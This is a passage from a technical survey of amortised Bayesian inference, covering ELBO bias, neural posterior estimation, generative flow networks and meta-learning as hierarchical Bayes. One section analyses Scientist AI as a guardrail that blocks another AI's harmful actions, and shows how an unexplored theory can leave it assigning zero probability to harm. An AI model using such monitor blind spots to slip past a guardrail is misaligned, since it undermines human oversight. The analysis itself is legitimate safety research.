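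*Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) found that the weights collapse as the number of hidden variables grows, so averaging stops helping unless the number of draws $K$ is impractically large. If this harms training, the paper recommends better approximations, better gradient estimates, or using all the draws for the ordinary ELBO.

A tight bound also doesn't imply that a single output of the inference network is close to the posterior. With large $K$, training pushes the network towards a good proposal distribution, so users have to weight its draws again at query time to get the benefit.

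### How an inexact posterior biases the model

Like wake-sleep's wake phase, training on the ELBO favours generative models whose posteriors are easy to approximate. This can change what a model learns even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Suppose a factorised inference network and a generative model are trained together on data from the alarm, which sounds 19% of the time. The true model, in which causes A and B each have probability 0.1, has an average ELBO of −0.61. A model in which A has probability 0.19 and B never occurs has an average ELBO of −0.49. Both models give the alarm the correct probability, but the network can easily represent the second model's posterior, so training on the ELBO selects the wrong model.

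Restricting the model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose the causes must have the same probability $r$, and the alarm must sound if and only if at least one is present. The best factorised approximation after an alarm has an ELBO of $\log r$, and after silence the posterior is exact, so training maximises

$$0.19\,\log r+0.81\times 2\log(1-r).$$

The maximum is at $r=0.19/1.81$, or about 0.105, whereas the maximum-likelihood value is 0.1. The learned model predicts an alarm 19.9% of the time. The error is small here, but more data would not reduce it.

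Burda and colleagues found a similar effect in real VAEs. They gave a model 50 hidden variables, but after training on the ELBO only 19 responded noticeably to the data. When they continued training on the 50-draw bound, the number of active variables rose to 22 and the negative log-likelihood improved from 86.76 to 84.88 nats. When they switched another model from the 50-draw bound to the ELBO, the number fell from 25 to 23 and the negative log-likelihood worsened from 84.78 to 86.02 nats. The ELBO itself therefore deactivates variables, although differences in optimisation may contribute.

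The same adaptation makes the approximation gap a misleading measure of how much is lost by using a simple family. Cremer and colleagues found that the best factorised normal approximation was 1.43 nats from the posterior in an MNIST model trained with that family, but 24.6 nats away in a model trained with the flexible family. The first gap was small partly because training had shaped the model's posteriors to fit the approximation. Larger decoders could adapt better, and the gap fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.63 with four.

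One solution is to use the ELBO only to train the inference network. Rohleff and Schropp do this for their drug-response models and fit the generative model to importance-weighted samples instead. They draw these samples from a distribution with heavier tails than the posterior, which keeps the weights bounded. They proved that the parameters then converge to the stationary points of the likelihood itself, without assuming anything about how well the inference network has been trained. This removes the bias from the generative model, though the inference network's output remains approximate.

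### The training, query and data limits for variational inference

For a fixed generative model, training brings amortised variational inference to the exact posterior if the network can represent that posterior and training finds the best weights. A flexible variational family that grows with the network could also approach the exact posterior, but a factorised family can do so only if the posterior itself factorises. If the generative model is learned too, a network that can represent the exact posterior removes the bias towards simple posteriors. However, as with wake-sleep, the model may still learn the wrong causes, even if inference within it is exact.

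A single pass through the network gives an approximation that doesn't improve with more computation per query. Semi-amortised and iterative inference do improve with more computation, but they converge at best to the member of the variational family closest to the posterior. Importance weighting the network's draws can give convergence to the exact posterior as the number of draws grows, if the network can propose every state that the posterior allows.

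In an ordinary VAE, every data point has its own hidden state, so each one is a separate inference problem. The limit of many observations matters when they concern the same hidden state, and a factorised approximation generally does not converge to the posterior in that limit. For example, if the posterior is normal and two variables keep a correlation of 0.9 as it narrows, the reverse KL divergence of the best factorised approximation stays at 0.83 nats however many observations there are.

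The amortisation gap may still shrink as the number of observations grows. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that summarise $n$ observations by averaging their features. In the one-dimensional case, the part of the gap that comes from the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. Averaging products of features as well makes it fall roughly as $1/n^2$. But the paper finds a separate error in these networks that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

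## Objectives that only the exact posterior minimises

When training also changes the generative model, the model can drift towards posteriors that the inference network can easily approximate. Keeping the model fixed prevents this and makes the exact posterior a fixed target. One can then choose a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises. Neural posterior estimation trains on such an objective using simulated pairs of hidden values and data, while generative flow networks use a formula for the prior times the likelihood.

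### Neural posterior estimation

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of a fixed model and $\phi$ for the weights of the inference network. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $x$ from the model with that $\theta$.
3. Run the network on $x$ to get a distribution $q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$.
4. Change the weights to raise $\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$.

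This is the sleep phase of wake-sleep with a simulator that never changes. It amounts to maximum likelihood with the simulated parameters as the observations. The loss is the log score, so training minimises the forward KL averaged over datasets. That average involves exact posteriors, but $p(x)\,p(\theta\mid x)$ equals $p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)$, so one can draw the parameters first and the data afterwards. The gradient is therefore

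$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)}\big[\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\big],$$

and each simulated pair gives an unbiased estimate of it. The likelihood appears only as a distribution to sample from. The method therefore works for simulators with a likelihood that nobody can compute, whereas the ELBO requires the value of $\log p(x\mid\theta)$.

Suppose $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and $x$ is $\theta$ plus standard normal noise. If the network outputs a normal distribution with mean $ax$ and variance $v$, the average loss is

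$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{(1-a)^2+a^2}{2v}.$$

It is lowest at $a=v=\tfrac12$, which is the exact posterior.

Averaging over datasets is essential because, for a single observed dataset, we cannot sample from $p(\theta\mid x)$ directly, and importance weighting gives biased gradients, as in the wake-phase updates of reweighted wake-sleep. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, point out that the amortised problem is therefore easier to analyse than fitting a single dataset.

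### Convergence to the best member of a family

The ELBO is generally not convex, even when the approximation is a normal distribution, so theorems about ELBO training usually guarantee only a local optimum. McNamara and colleagues proved a global result for the average forward KL.

They start by ignoring the weights and treating the network as an arbitrary function $f$ from datasets to distributions. The distributions must belong to an exponential family, which has the form

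$$q(\theta;\eta)=h(\theta)\exp\big(\eta^{\top}T(\theta)-A(\eta)\big).$$

For normal distributions, $T(\theta)$ consists of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$. The function $A$ makes the total probability 1, and $\eta$ holds the parameters that the network outputs. For one dataset, the forward KL is a constant plus

$$A(\eta)-\eta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid x)}[T(\theta)].$$

$A$ is strictly convex and the other term is linear, so there is at most one minimum. At that minimum, the approximation has the same average $T(\theta)$ as the posterior, so a normal approximation has the posterior's mean and variance. Averaging over datasets preserves convexity, so at most one function $f$ minimises the whole objective.

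Gradient descent changes the weights, though, and the objective isn't convex in those. The second part of the proof deals with this by using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight update made in response to dataset $x'$ changes the output for dataset $x$:

$$K_\phi(x,x')=J_\phi f(x)\,J_\phi f(x')^{\top},$$

where $J_\phi f$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In some architectures, this kernel approaches a fixed $K_\infty$ as the hidden layer gets wider. If $\ell(x,f(x))$ is the forward KL for dataset $x$, the outputs then change during training according to

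$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\big[K_\infty(x,x')\,\nabla_f\,\ell(x',f_t(x'))\big].$$

This is gradient descent on the convex objective in the space of functions. By the theorem, for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a training time at which the loss, in the limit of infinite width, is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The proof assumes one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a compact data space, a positive-definite limiting kernel and gradients averaged over all possible datasets.

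The minimiser is the best member of the chosen family, which need not be the posterior. Suppose a posterior has two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The normal approximation with the lowest forward KL has mean 0 and standard deviation 5.1, so its density is highest near 0, where the posterior density is very low. The theorem guarantees convergence to this approximation, even though its forward KL is 0.94 nats.

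A more flexible family can reduce the error but may fall outside the theorem. Normalising flows can closely approximate a two-peaked posterior, but they are not an exponential family in the network's outputs. If there are finitely many hidden states, the network can give each state its own probability. These distributions form an exponential family that can match or approach every posterior, but $n$ present-or-absent causes require nearly $2^n$ outputs.

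### Experiments on local optima

McNamara and colleagues first checked whether finite networks behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained a network to infer an angle from a noisy point on a circle and compared it with a version that is linear in its weights, as an infinitely wide network would be. The two differed at a width of 64 units but were nearly identical at 1,024.

The second test shows how a local optimum can give the wrong answer. Five cluster centres lie near −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, all shifted by the same unknown amount, and the network has to infer the shift and the five centres in order. Any reordering of the centres fits the data points equally well, and only the prior favours the correct order. Forward-KL training got the order right in all 100 runs with either of two normal families. ELBO training got it right in 3 runs with one family and 2 with the other, although it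 estimated the shift well.

Another test used 1,000 handwritten digits, all rotated by 260 degrees. Zeros, ones and eights look much the same upside down, and a six becomes a nine, so an angle half a turn away is also plausible. Training that maximised an importance-weighted bound often got stuck at a wrong angle, depending on where the search started. Forward-KL training reached 260 degrees from every starting point.

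In a smaller version with 50 digits, the team used the same network and settings for both objectives. Forward-KL training gave the better approximation even when measured by the reverse KL, which ELBO training minimises.

These tests favour the forward KL in one respect. Each posterior has one dominant peak, so a single-peaked distribution describes it well and restricting the family does little harm. McNamara and colleagues also list cases where the ELBO may be the better choice: when the likelihood is nearly convex around the solution, when a fast deterministic optimiser is available, when the generative model has parameters to learn, or when there are too few observations to justify amortisation.

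### Accuracy and break-even in multilevel models

*Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 2026) compared neural posterior estimation with Stan, a widely used program for MCMC. Multilevel models describe groups that share a common distribution, such as schools in one trial. The number of unknowns grows with the number of groups, so a network with a fixed number of outputs can't handle these models directly.

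Their method extends Stuhlmüller and colleagues' algorithm for reversing Bayesian networks. It puts two copies of each group into the model's graph and tests whether one copy still depends on the other given the data and the shared parameters. If it doesn't, one network can infer every group separately. Sometimes no ordering achieves this for all groups, as in the model of a bird survey where each count depends on both the place and the year. The method then infers the years one after another, each given the years before it, and treats the places separately.

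| Model | Training | Network, per dataset | Stan, per dataset | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching effects in eight schools | 1 minute | 0.04 s | about the same | none |
| Agreement between annotators of skin lesions | 1.5 hours | 2 s | 13 minutes | 7 datasets |
| UK Breeding Bird Survey | 12 hours | 4 s | 35 minutes | 21 datasets |

The times are for about 4,000 independent posterior draws. For the bird survey, training pays for itself after

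$$\frac{12\times 3600}{35\times 60-4}=\frac{43{,}200}{2{,}096}\approx 20.6$$

datasets. This leaves out the time to design the network and any failed training runs, so the practical figure is probably higher. Someone with a single survey to analyse would do better with Stan. But a calibration check with 400 simulated datasets would take Stan nearly ten days, while the network would need 27 minutes after its 12 hours of training.

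The bird model has more than 6,500 parameters, and the network's estimates agreed well with Stan's, except that it slightly underestimated the standard deviations between regions and between survey squares. Habermann and colleagues warn that a network typically works only for numbers of groups within its training range. They trained this one on surveys of exactly 31 years, so adding another year of counts may require retraining. As with any method trained on simulations, the estimates can also be inaccurate if the simulator misdescribes the real process.

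### Posteriors with several peaks

*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) includes a test on a regression with two unknown coefficients and a prior with eight separate peaks arranged in a circle. The network learned a velocity field that moves random draws from a simple distribution to the posterior. Training used a squared error on simulated pairs instead of the log score, so it needed no likelihood either.

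The network's draws covered all eight peaks. Its KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.273, compared with 0.254 for MCMC, and it took 0.82 seconds per task instead of 2.76. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because a posterior over two coefficients is easy to explore and the eight peaks were the same in every task.

A harder test in the same paper gave worse results. Each regression's 20 coefficients formed one vector from a fixed list, and the network had to estimate them from 10 to 30 observations. With five vectors on the list, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 98% of the time for one architecture and 99.9% for another. With 50 vectors, coverage fell to 32% and 62% respectively, and the first architecture's estimates were less accurate than those from ridge regression, which analyses each task alone (an average squared error of 6.2 compared with 4.8).

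The networks in this test learned by minimising the squared error of a single estimate. The posterior mean minimises this objective, which doesn't reward correct intervals, so the coverage figures are no evidence against neural posterior estimation. They do show that training on simulated tasks is not enough to produce correct intervals without an objective for the whole distribution.

### Generative flow networks

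Unlike neural posterior estimation, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) needs a formula for the likelihood but no simulated pairs. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) define it as a network that builds an object step by step and samples each finished object $z$ with probability proportional to a reward $R(z)$. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$, this is the posterior. The design suits hidden states made of discrete parts, such as graphs and programs.

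A forward policy $P_F$ gives the probability of each building step, and a backward policy $P_B$ gives the probability of each way to undo a step. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, sets out several conditions that tie them to the reward. One of these, trajectory balance, applies to every sequence of states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$ that starts from nothing and ends with the finished object $z$:

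$$Z\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}P_F(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=R(z)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1}).$$

The constant $Z$ is learned too. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

If the loss is zero for every sequence, the sampler produces each object $z$ with probability exactly $R(z)/Z$. Summing the equation over all sequences that end in a given $z$ gives $Z$ times the probability of sampling $z$ on the left and $R(z)$ on the right, because the backward probabilities of all the ways to take $z$ apart sum to 1. Summing over all objects then shows that $Z$ is the total reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, $Z$ is the probability of the data, the denominator of Bayes' rule.

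In the alarm example, a sampler could start with no causes and add A or B one at a time until it stops. The rewards after an alarm are 0.09 for A alone, 0.09 for B alone, 0.01 for both and 0 for neither. Suppose the backward policy is equally likely to remove either cause when both are present. The solution has $Z=0.19$. The sampler starts with A or B with probability ½ each, then adds the other cause with probability 1/19. For the sequence "add A, stop", the left side is 0.19 × ½ × 18/19 = 0.09, which equals the reward for A alone. For "add A, add B", both sides are 0.005. The sampler produces "both" with probability 1/19, the exact posterior probability.

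A small loss on every sequence also guarantees a small error in the sampling probabilities. If the two logarithms differ by at most $\delta$ on every sequence, each sampling probability is within a factor of $e^{2\delta}$ of the correct one. For $\delta=0.1$, this factor is 1.22.

Because balance must hold on every sequence, training can use sequences from any source, including sequences that lead to objects the current sampler rarely produces. In the talk abstract *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio describes this as an advantage over methods that must reweight samples from a different distribution.

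Deleu used GFlowNets to infer which variables in a dataset directly influence which others. Each hypothesis is a directed graph without cycles. There are 29,281 such graphs for five variables, but more than $10^{72}$ for 20. Deleu's thesis compares GFlowNets with exact posteriors for small graphs, then applies them to 20 variables, where there are too many graphs to compute the exact posterior by listing them all. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models with GFlowNet objectives to sample missing text or intermediate reasoning steps from a posterior. They found this an effective alternative to maximum-likelihood training and reward maximisation.

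### The argument that the error vanishes

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed GFlowNets, has used them to argue for a strong training limit. According to Bengio, scaling up these methods could give predictors whose approximation error goes to zero as the network's size and training time grow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a long paper from 2025, makes the case in more detail. The argument has five premises:

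1. The exact posterior is the only distribution with a training loss of zero.
2. The model supplies unlimited training examples, so a larger network doesn't overfit.
3. A large enough network can represent the posterior for every query.
4. Training drives the loss on the examples it uses towards zero.
5. Those examples eventually include every hidden state that matters.

If all five premises hold, the network's answers converge to the exact posterior. Trajectory balance provides the first. The second also holds for a known model, because training can evaluate the reward function any number of times. Bengio and colleagues therefore worry about underfitting rather than overfitting.

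The argument matters for Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts and explains the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides it into a world model, which samples theories from their posterior given the data, and an inference machine, which averages over theories to answer questions. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

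Suppose two theories have equal prior probability and explain the data equally well. Under the first, an action is harmless; under the second, it causes harm with probability 0.2. The posterior predictive probability of harm is therefore 0.1. A model trained in the ordinary way may learn only the first theory and assign harm a probability of zero. A system that converges to the posterior would make this error less often as computing power grows. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes the aim as greater assurance of safety with more computation.

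In a newer version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assume convergence instead of deriving it. They require an objective that only the posterior minimises, and assume that the share of queries with more than a small error goes to zero as training continues. From this they prove that confident errors, such as putting the probability of harm below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%, become vanishingly rare. The result is an average over the queries that users ask, so large errors on rare queries remain possible. They leave corrections for finite computation to future work.

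The paper's safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. The bound is $C\times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of such predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. It holds even if training hasn't converged. The paper argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither number has been measured for a real network, and the theorem doesn't cover errors caused merely by too little computation. *AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI the correspondingly limited role of predicting risks, which separate safety checks compare with fixed thresholds.

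### Capacity

For any finite set of queries, a large enough neural network could store every answer, so the third premise is plausible if network size is unlimited. However, Dagum and Luby's hardness result implies that neural networks of polynomial size cannot approximate every query in every Bayesian network, unless every problem in NP has small circuits, which few theorists believe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page but which is computationally infeasible to play perfectly. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* likewise concludes that the inference machine must be very powerful, while the amount of real data limits the useful size of the world model.

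One reply is that the network needn't answer every query in a single pass. The Scientist AI designs also let it generate intermediate explanations, evaluate them and average the results, just as a proof sketch can make a conjecture easier to judge. This uses more computation for the query, so the answer no longer relies on the training limit alone.

Another reply is that approximate theories can reduce the computation needed for inference, just as chemists use approximations rather than solve the equations of quantum physics for every large molecule. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that if the inference machine estimates how well each theory fits the data, it will tend to underrate theories that require more computation. The world model then favours theories that the inference machine can handle easily, much as ELBO training favours models with simple posteriors.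 More computation should reduce this bias, but with any finite amount, the system approximates a different posterior from the intended one.

### Optimisation

An objective can have a unique minimum among distributions and still be hard to minimise by changing a network's weights. The theorem by McNamara and colleagues best supports the fourth premise, since it shows that gradient descent can reach the global minimum despite a non-convex loss. But it covers only the forward KL with exponential families and one very wide hidden layer. A GFlowNet minimises a different loss, usually with a deeper network.

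For neural posterior estimation, the third and fourth premises are in tension. A proof of global convergence covers simple families, which usually don't contain the posterior, but doesn't apply to the flexible families that can come much closer to it. The overconfident networks in Hermans and colleagues' tests belonged to flexible families, although those tests don't refute a claim about unlimited training.

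There is also little evidence that these methods work at the scale Scientist AI would need. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried them only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

### Exploration

The fifth premise is the weakest for GFlowNets, because training evaluates the reward only for objects that have been proposed. In the alarm example, suppose the sampler always starts with A, then stops with probability 0.9 or adds B with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the backward policy always removes B first and that $Z$ is 0.1. Both sequences the sampler generates satisfy trajectory balance exactly, so the loss on them is zero and training on them changes nothing. Yet the sampler never produces "B alone", which has a posterior probability of 9/19. It has found one of the two reverse-KL fits,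 and its estimate of the probability of an alarm is 0.1 instead of 0.19.

Training on some sequences that start with B would expose the error at once. This is easy with two causes, but if a good theory takes 100 yes-or-no choices to write down, random exploration finds it about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. No exploration method can be fast on every problem unless P equals NP, because the reward could be positive only for solutions to a hard logical formula. A method that gives every sequence some probability would eventually find them all, so the guarantee still holds in the limit, but there is no useful bound on the time.

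*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and says that only visiting every spot guarantees success. As partial remedies, it suggests that a network may generalise from known peaks to guess where others lie, and that training can concentrate on regions where the current approximation is poor. Designers can also supply every existing scientific theory as a starting point. The system would then at least consider every explanation people have already proposed, though it could still miss better ones.

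For smaller errors around known theories, the paper proposes confidence intervals and a more cautious threshold for blocking actions. These intervals offer little protection against a missing theory. If the world model never finds the second theory in the earlier example, it will assign zero probability to harm, and the theories it has found may give no reason to doubt that estimate.

Neural posterior estimation largely avoids this search, because each simulated dataset comes with the hidden state that produced it. When a network is trained on simulated alarms, its training data includes "B alone" as often as "A alone". But a theory with a prior probability of one in a billion appears in only about one in a billion simulations, even if it is the best explanation of the observed data.

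## Gradient-based meta-learning as hierarchical Bayes

Neural posterior estimation and generative flow networks start from a prior that someone has specified. Often there is no such prior, only data from many related tasks, such as classifying different sets of animals from a few photographs of each kind. Meta-learning uses earlier tasks to make new ones easier to learn. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) does this by finding starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Under some assumptions, the starting weights are the mean of a learned prior and the gradient steps are approximate Bayesian inference. The match is exact only for linear models, and even there the implied prior changes with the amount of data.

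### Two loops of gradient descent

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, split each task's data into a training set and a test set. Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks.
2. For each task $i$, copy the starting weights $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps on the task's training set. This gives the adapted weights $\phi_i$.
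3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights on the task's test set.
4. Change $\theta$ to lower the sum of these test losses.

With a single inner step of size $\alpha$, the two loops are

$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta,D_i^{\text{train}}),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_i L(\phi_i,D_i^{\text{test}}).$$

The starting weights may do badly on every task, as long as one gradient step on a task produces weights that do well on it. The method is called "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that gradient descent can train.

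In one test, each task was to fit a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. After meta-training, a network that saw a few points from one half of the input range could also infer the wave in the other half. A network pretrained on all the waves couldn't, because the same input has different outputs in different waves. In a harder test, the network saw one image from each of five new classes and had to classify further images. MAML classified 48.7% correctly, compared with 28.9% for fine-tuning a conventionally trained network and 41.1% for copying the label of the most similar image.

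The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so it involves second derivatives. Leaving these out made the computation about a third faster and hardly changed the accuracy (48.1%).

Finn and colleagues suggested that if a network's features suit many tasks, changing mainly the last layer may be enough to adapt to a new task. Raghu and colleagues later found that this largely explains MAML's success in image classification, since the features change little during adaptation. This matters for the Bayesian reading because a network with fixed features is a linear model in its last layer.

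### The argument and its premises

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, start from a model in which each task $j$ has its own weights $\phi_j$, drawn from a prior that depends on shared parameters $\theta$. The probability of all the data $X$ is then

$$p(X\mid\theta)=\prod_j\int p(x_j\mid\phi_j)\,p(\phi_j\mid\theta)\,d\phi_j.$$

Choosing the $\theta$ that maximises this probability is called empirical Bayes, because the data determine the prior. Four premises connect it to MAML:

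1. A single value of $\theta$ is good enough, so there is no need for a distribution over it. This is reasonable if there are many tasks.
2. The outer loop may score only the test data, given the training data. The full log probability also includes a term for the training data, which MAML leaves out.
3. A single value of $\phi_j$ can replace the integral. This is accurate only if the posterior over $\phi_j$ is sharply peaked.
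4. A few gradient steps find the most probable value of $\phi_j$, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The fourth premise holds exactly for linear regression with squared error, and a model with one weight shows why. Let the noise have variance 1 and the loss be half the sum of squared errors, with curvature $\lambda$ (the sum of the squared inputs). Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the least-squares solution by $1-\alpha\lambda$. After $k$ steps from $\theta$, a fraction $(1-\alpha\lambda)^k$ of the distance remains. The MAP estimate under a normal prior with mean $\theta$ and variance $q$ leaves a fraction $1/(1+\lambda q)$. The two are equal if

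$$q=\frac{(1-\alpha\lambda)^{-k}-1}{\lambda}.$$

Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a normal prior centred on the starting point, if the step is small enough to keep $\alpha\lambda$ below 1. With several weights, the same formula applies along each principal direction of the inputs. For small steps, $q$ is roughly $\alpha k$. Accordingly, Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe the implied prior's variance as growing with the number of steps in *Bayesian models and neural networks*.

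But $q$ also depends on $\lambda$, and therefore on the inputs and their number, whereas a real prior over the weights doesn't change with the size of the dataset. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) reflects this dependence in its notation, which gives the implied prior a separate covariance matrix for each task.

For nonlinear networks, Grant and colleagues make the weaker claim that one can interpret the adapted weights as the peak of an "implicit posterior" that results from the loss and the early stopping together. These weights need not be the most probable ones under any prior chosen in advance, and nothing guarantees that the same prior would explain the adapted weights for two different datasets.

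### A worked example: estimating a mean

Suppose that each task has an unknown mean $\mu$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around a common centre. The task's $n$ observations scatter around $\mu$, also with variance 1. The model's only weight is its estimate of $\mu$, and the loss is half the average squared difference between this estimate and the observations. The gradient at $\theta$ is then $\theta-\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the sample mean. One step of size 0.5 and the exact posterior mean are

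$$\phi=\theta+\tfrac12(\bar x-\theta),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mu\mid x_{1:n}]=\theta+\tfrac{n}{n+1}(\bar x-\theta).$$

Given enough tasks, the outer loop sets $\theta$ to the common centre, which is the correct prior mean. But the step always moves halfway to the sample mean, while the exact posterior mean gets closer to the sample mean as observations accumulate, so the two agree only at $n=1$. With nine observations that average 2 and a prior mean of 0, the step gives 1 and the exact posterior mean is 1.8. The posterior standard deviation is 0.32, so the step is off by 2.5 standard deviations.

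The formula for $q$ gives an implied prior variance of $1/n$ here. The implied prior therefore narrows with each additional observation, which exactly cancels the extra evidence.

The step also gives no variance for $\mu$. If the model predicts the next observation from $\phi$ alone, its prediction has variance 1, but the correct variance is $1+1/(n+1)$. The amortisation error in the last column of the table measures the combined effect of both faults. It is the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution to the model's prediction.

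| Observations | Exact move towards sample mean | Move after one step | Exact posterior standard deviation | Amortisation error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

More steps help if their number depends on $n$. After $k$ steps the estimate has moved $1-0.5^k$ of the way, so the exact mean requires $k=\log_2(n+1)$, which is one step for one observation, two steps for three observations and three steps for seven. Any fixed number of steps gives the wrong mean for most datasets. Five steps would reduce the error for very large datasets to 0.0005 nats but raise the error for a single observation from 0.05 to 0.27 nats, because the prior would have almost no effect on the estimate.

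A learned step size has the same problem. If every training task has nine observations, the outer loop can learn a step of 0.9, which gives the exact posterior mean for those tasks. On a task with one observation, the same step would move the estimate 0.9 of the way to that observation instead of 0.5. A step size of $n/(n+1)$ would give the correct mean for every $n$, but the method would still not produce a posterior variance.

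### Variants that return a distribution

A single set of adapted weights can represent some uncertainty, because a classifier outputs probabilities and the outer loop's log score rewards accurate ones. But its predictions for several new observations are independent, although the observations all depend on the same unknown weights. In the example with one observation, the next two should have a correlation of 1/3, but MAML's predictions have none. Several variants therefore return a distribution over a task's weights.

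Grant and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the adapted weights, with covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights. In the example, this curvature is $n+1$ if one knows the prior variance, so the approximation has the exact posterior variance, $1/(n+1)$. But its centre is still only halfway to the sample mean. With nine observations averaging 2, the nominal 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.62 and misses the exact posterior mean of 1.8.

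Even the curvature takes too much computation to calculate exactly for a neural network, so the method approximates it in blocks. It also replaces the implied prior with a normal distribution of fixed width. Its accuracy was 49.4% on the test with five new image classes, compared with 48.7% for MAML. Both figures have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Training took nine hours instead of five.

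*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) represents uncertainty with a normal distribution over starting weights. For a new task, the method shifts the distribution's mean by a gradient step, draws starting weights from the shifted distribution, and adapts them by gradient descent. Repeated draws give different solutions, which helps when a few examples fit more than one rule. Meta-training maximises a lower bound like the one used for variational autoencoders.

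The result can be a complicated distribution, because adapting a nonlinear network distorts the normal draws. But each draw leads to one set of adapted weights, and the spread of the starting points doesn't depend on the task's data. In the example, a step of size 0.5 halves the distance between any two starting points. If the starting points have variance $\sigma^2$, the answers have variance $\sigma^2/4$ for every $n$, which is correct for at most one dataset size.

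Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, keep $M$ copies of the network, called particles, and move them together. With a similarity function $\kappa$ and a step size $\epsilon$, each particle $\phi_m$ moves by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\kappa(\phi_j,\phi_m)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}\log p(\phi_j\mid D)+\nabla_{\phi_j}\kappa(\phi_j,\phi_m)\Big].$$

The first term pulls the particles towards probable weights, and the second pushes them apart. The particles can settle around several separate peaks, which a normal distribution can't represent. With one particle, the procedure reduces to MAML. The outer loop trains the particles' starting positions so that a few updates bring them close to where further updates, with the test data added, would take them. In practice, one initial update and one further update worked well.

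The inner loop in this method follows the posterior, which includes an explicit prior, whereas MAML's follows only the loss on the data. More moves therefore bring the particles closer to a posterior instead of a maximum-likelihood fit. But the explicit prior in the experiments is centred on zero. The starting positions hold what the network has learned from earlier tasks, and they matter less as the number of moves grows.

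Ravi and Beatson's amortised Bayesian meta-learning puts the learned prior into the objective itself. As *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) describes it, the method gives each task a normal distribution $q_\theta(\phi_i\mid D_i)$ and minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(\phi_i\mid D_i)}\big[\log p(D_i\mid\phi_i)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\phi_i\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(\phi_i\mid\theta)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

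The bracketed term is the negative evidence lower bound for one task. In the example, for a given prior, it is lowest at the exact posterior, which has the right mean and variance for every $n$. The posterior over a neural network's weights is rarely normal, so the approximation gap remains in that case. A few gradient steps may also not reach the best normal distribution.

### Distilling a Bayesian prior into a network

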